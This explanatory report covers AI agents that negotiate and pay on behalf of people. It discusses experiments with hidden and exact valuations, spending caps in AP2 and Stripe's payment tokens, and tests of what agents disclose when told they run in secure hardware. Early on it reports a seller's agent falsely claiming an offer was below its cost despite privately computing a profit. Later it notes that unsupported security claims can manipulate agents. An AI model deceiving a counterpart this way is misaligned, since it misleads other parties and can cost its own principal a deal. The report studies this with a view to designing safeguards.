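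Secrecy can also prevent good deals. With six messages, seven of the ten models did better when both agents saw the exact figures, as measured by a score that counts both agreement and balance. When the researchers paired different models, every pairing did better with exact figures if the possible gain was 15 or less. If the gain was more than 35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 did worse with them.

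A narrow range of workable prices is hard to guess, and hidden limits let agents bluff. In one negotiation, a good cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The seller's agent said that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had just calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private explanation. The buyer's agent believed the claim and made a final offer of 26. The seller's agent refused that too and gave up a gain of 3.6, a mistake that a check on acceptances can't correct.

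In the auctions, giving traders exact figures usually led to fewer deals. Nine of the ten models achieved a smaller share of the possible gains than when traders knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked. The share fell from 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. The submitted prices would still have matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more, most models' buyers offered less, and neither side could revise its price.

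One compromise, based on the middle level of information, would be for neutral software to compare the buyer's cap with the seller's threshold and reveal only whether a deal is possible. The software could also propose the price. Erdogan and colleagues tried such a mediator in a different game, in which agents swapped quantities of two goods. The mediator was another copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the joint gains. It came close to the maximum when it saw everyone's exact values, whereas agents who negotiated directly did better if they knew only each other's rankings. In the 100/20 sale, a mediator that split the gains evenly would propose 60. But a buyer who falsely reported a value of 60 would get a price of 40, so principals would have an incentive to lie.

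An outside check also makes it easier to keep a cap secret, because the agent can't reveal a figure it never had. But repeated attempts can expose the cap, just as they can expose a seller's threshold, so a principal might allow only a few.

### Spending limits in Google's payment standard

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The user signs a payment mandate, a tamper-evident digital document that sets out the limits, and then leaves the agent to shop.

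When the agent tries to pay, the company that supplies the payment credentials compares the purchase with the mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this check to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses language models for other tasks. If the purchase breaks a limit, the company returns an error instead of the credentials. AP2's cap is therefore a blocking limit, although the error can bring the user back to approve the purchase in person.

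AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines one limit for a single payment and another for the total of several payments. Suppose a user sets a total budget of $1,000 for monthly orders that should cost $80 each. An agent that pays $95 instead will place ten orders, overpaying by a total of $150, before the budget blocks the eleventh.

The agent drafts the mandate, and a screen that no language model controls shows it to the user for approval. If the agent asks for a cap of $2,000 instead of $200, the user has to notice. Confusion over units could cause a similar mistake. The standard defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50.

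The merchant receives a separate document called a checkout mandate, which can restrict the shops and items the agent may choose but has no standard field for a price limit. This should hide the cap from the seller, but doesn't guarantee it. One company can act as both the merchant and its payment processor, which sees the payment mandate. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 works with, also puts the payment mandate in the payment section of the checkout request. Unless that section is encrypted, the merchant may be able to read the mandate.

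By then, the merchant has already signed a checkout that includes the price, so the cap can't affect that price. It could affect the price of the next purchase, particularly if the same mandate covers repeated orders.

### Payment tokens from OpenAI and Stripe

Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a rival standard that the payments company built with OpenAI and Meta. The latest version it lists is from April 2026. The standard was first used for purchases inside ChatGPT, but that checkout feature closed in March 2026, according to the payments company Eco. In November, Lumar's *ACP* described adoption as receding, although the specification survives as payment infrastructure.

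Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant's payment company issues a single-use token in place of the buyer's card details. The token works only for one merchant and one checkout session, and it has an expiry time and a maximum amount. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* reference requires all of these restrictions.

In OpenAI's example, however, the maximum is the checkout total, and Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* likewise says that the agent sets it to match the transaction total, so it isn't really a budget cap. If an agent has agreed to pay 120 for a good worth 100, the token's maximum will be 120. This protects the buyer from a merchant who then tries to charge 150, but not from the agent's mistake. To guard against that mistake, the principal has to set the limit before the agent agrees to a price.

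Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists the token's maximum among the details sellers can see. This does no harm when the maximum equals the agreed total. But if a principal set the maximum at their real budget of 100 for a purchase at 60, the seller would learn the budget, and the token wouldn't prevent a charge of 100.

The specification doesn't state what happens to a charge above the maximum, but it includes no step for reducing the charge to fit. Documentation from Lago, which makes billing software, says that Stripe rejects a payment when the token is invalid, expired or exhausted, so in practice this limit also appears to block payments rather than reduce them.

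| Limit | Who sets it | Effect on a payment above the limit | Visible to the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, single payment | The user approves it before the agent shops | Blocks it | Not by design, but possibly in practice |
| AP2, total budget | The user approves it before the agent shops | Blocks it once the total would be too high | Not by design, but possibly in practice |
| Stripe's payment token | The agent sets it to match the total | Appears to block it | Yes |

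It makes sense for a payment limit to block any payment that exceeds it, because the buyer and seller have already agreed on a price. A truncating cap like the one in the 2025 model has to change the offer before it reaches the seller, so it belongs between the two agents instead of between the buyer's agent and the bank.

Neither standard provides an equivalent limit for sellers. AP2 allows a minimum payment, but it is part of the buyer's mandate. A merchant whose prices come from a language model would need its own software to check each price before signing the checkout.

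### Whether an agent can tell that it is in secure hardware

In the 2025 model, each side can check which program the sealed hardware is running, but its agent can't inspect the hardware directly. A language model works the same way in a sealed environment as on an ordinary server, and its only information about its surroundings comes from the text it receives.

In March 2026, Bottazzi and Park tested how such text affects what a seller's agent reveals. A buyer's agent asked about an invention, and a separate model scored the seller's reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure). The experiment produced 2,000 replies across ten models and ten inventions.

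| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It was in secure hardware | 0.445 |
| It was in secure hardware, and a check of the certificate passed | 0.468 |
| It was in secure hardware, but a check of the certificate failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check than after the claim alone. After a successful check, seven revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163.

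The scores measure information instead of value, and a real agent could reveal more in later messages, so they are only a rough guide to the gains realised. If they did measure the share of an invention's value on offer, an average of 0.468 would mean that the pair realised less than half of the possible gains. An earlier experiment also suggests that agents make poor use of secure settings. Language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under the confidentiality rules of the 2025 model.

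An unsupported claim of security also raised the models' average disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest buyer could exploit this by claiming that an ordinary server is secure. The inventor can prevent this by having software verify the certificate before the seller's agent receives the invention, so that the agent has nothing to reveal if the check fails. If the check succeeds, the software can automatically show the whole invention to the buyer's agent, and the seller's agent doesn't have to judge whether the setting is safe.

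Bottazzi and Park simulated both the secure hardware and the certificate checks. Tests in real sealed hardware would be hard to score, because nobody outside could read the replies. The newest models they tested date from early 2026, so current ones may respond differently.

### A poor price that passes every check

All these checks compare a price with a limit, so they don't catch a bad price within the limit. In an example from AP2's documentation, a user sets a maximum of $200, and the agent pays $199 for a pair of gold trainers. The check passes, and it would pass even if another shop sold the same trainers for $150.

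In Erdogan and colleagues' six-message negotiations, Grok 4.7 sellers who went first and knew the buyer's value got 98.7% of the gains from trade. If the buyer values an item at 100 and the seller values it at 20, that share would mean a price of about 99. A budget cap of 100 would allow that price, although the buyer would gain only about 1.

The records that AP2 keeps for disputes may not help such a buyer. The signed mandate and the receipt can show that the payment was above the user's limit, or that the merchant charged the wrong amount. But if the agent only bargained badly, the same documents show that the user authorised the payment.

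The software would need its own estimate of a good price to detect a poor one, perhaps from list prices or earlier purchases. It could then require the principal's approval for any price well above the estimate, using something like AP2's procedure for bringing the user back. That would catch more overpayments, but it would interrupt good deals whenever the estimate was too low. A firm that buys the same part every week can compare its agent's prices over time, but a buyer of a new invention may have no comparable sale.
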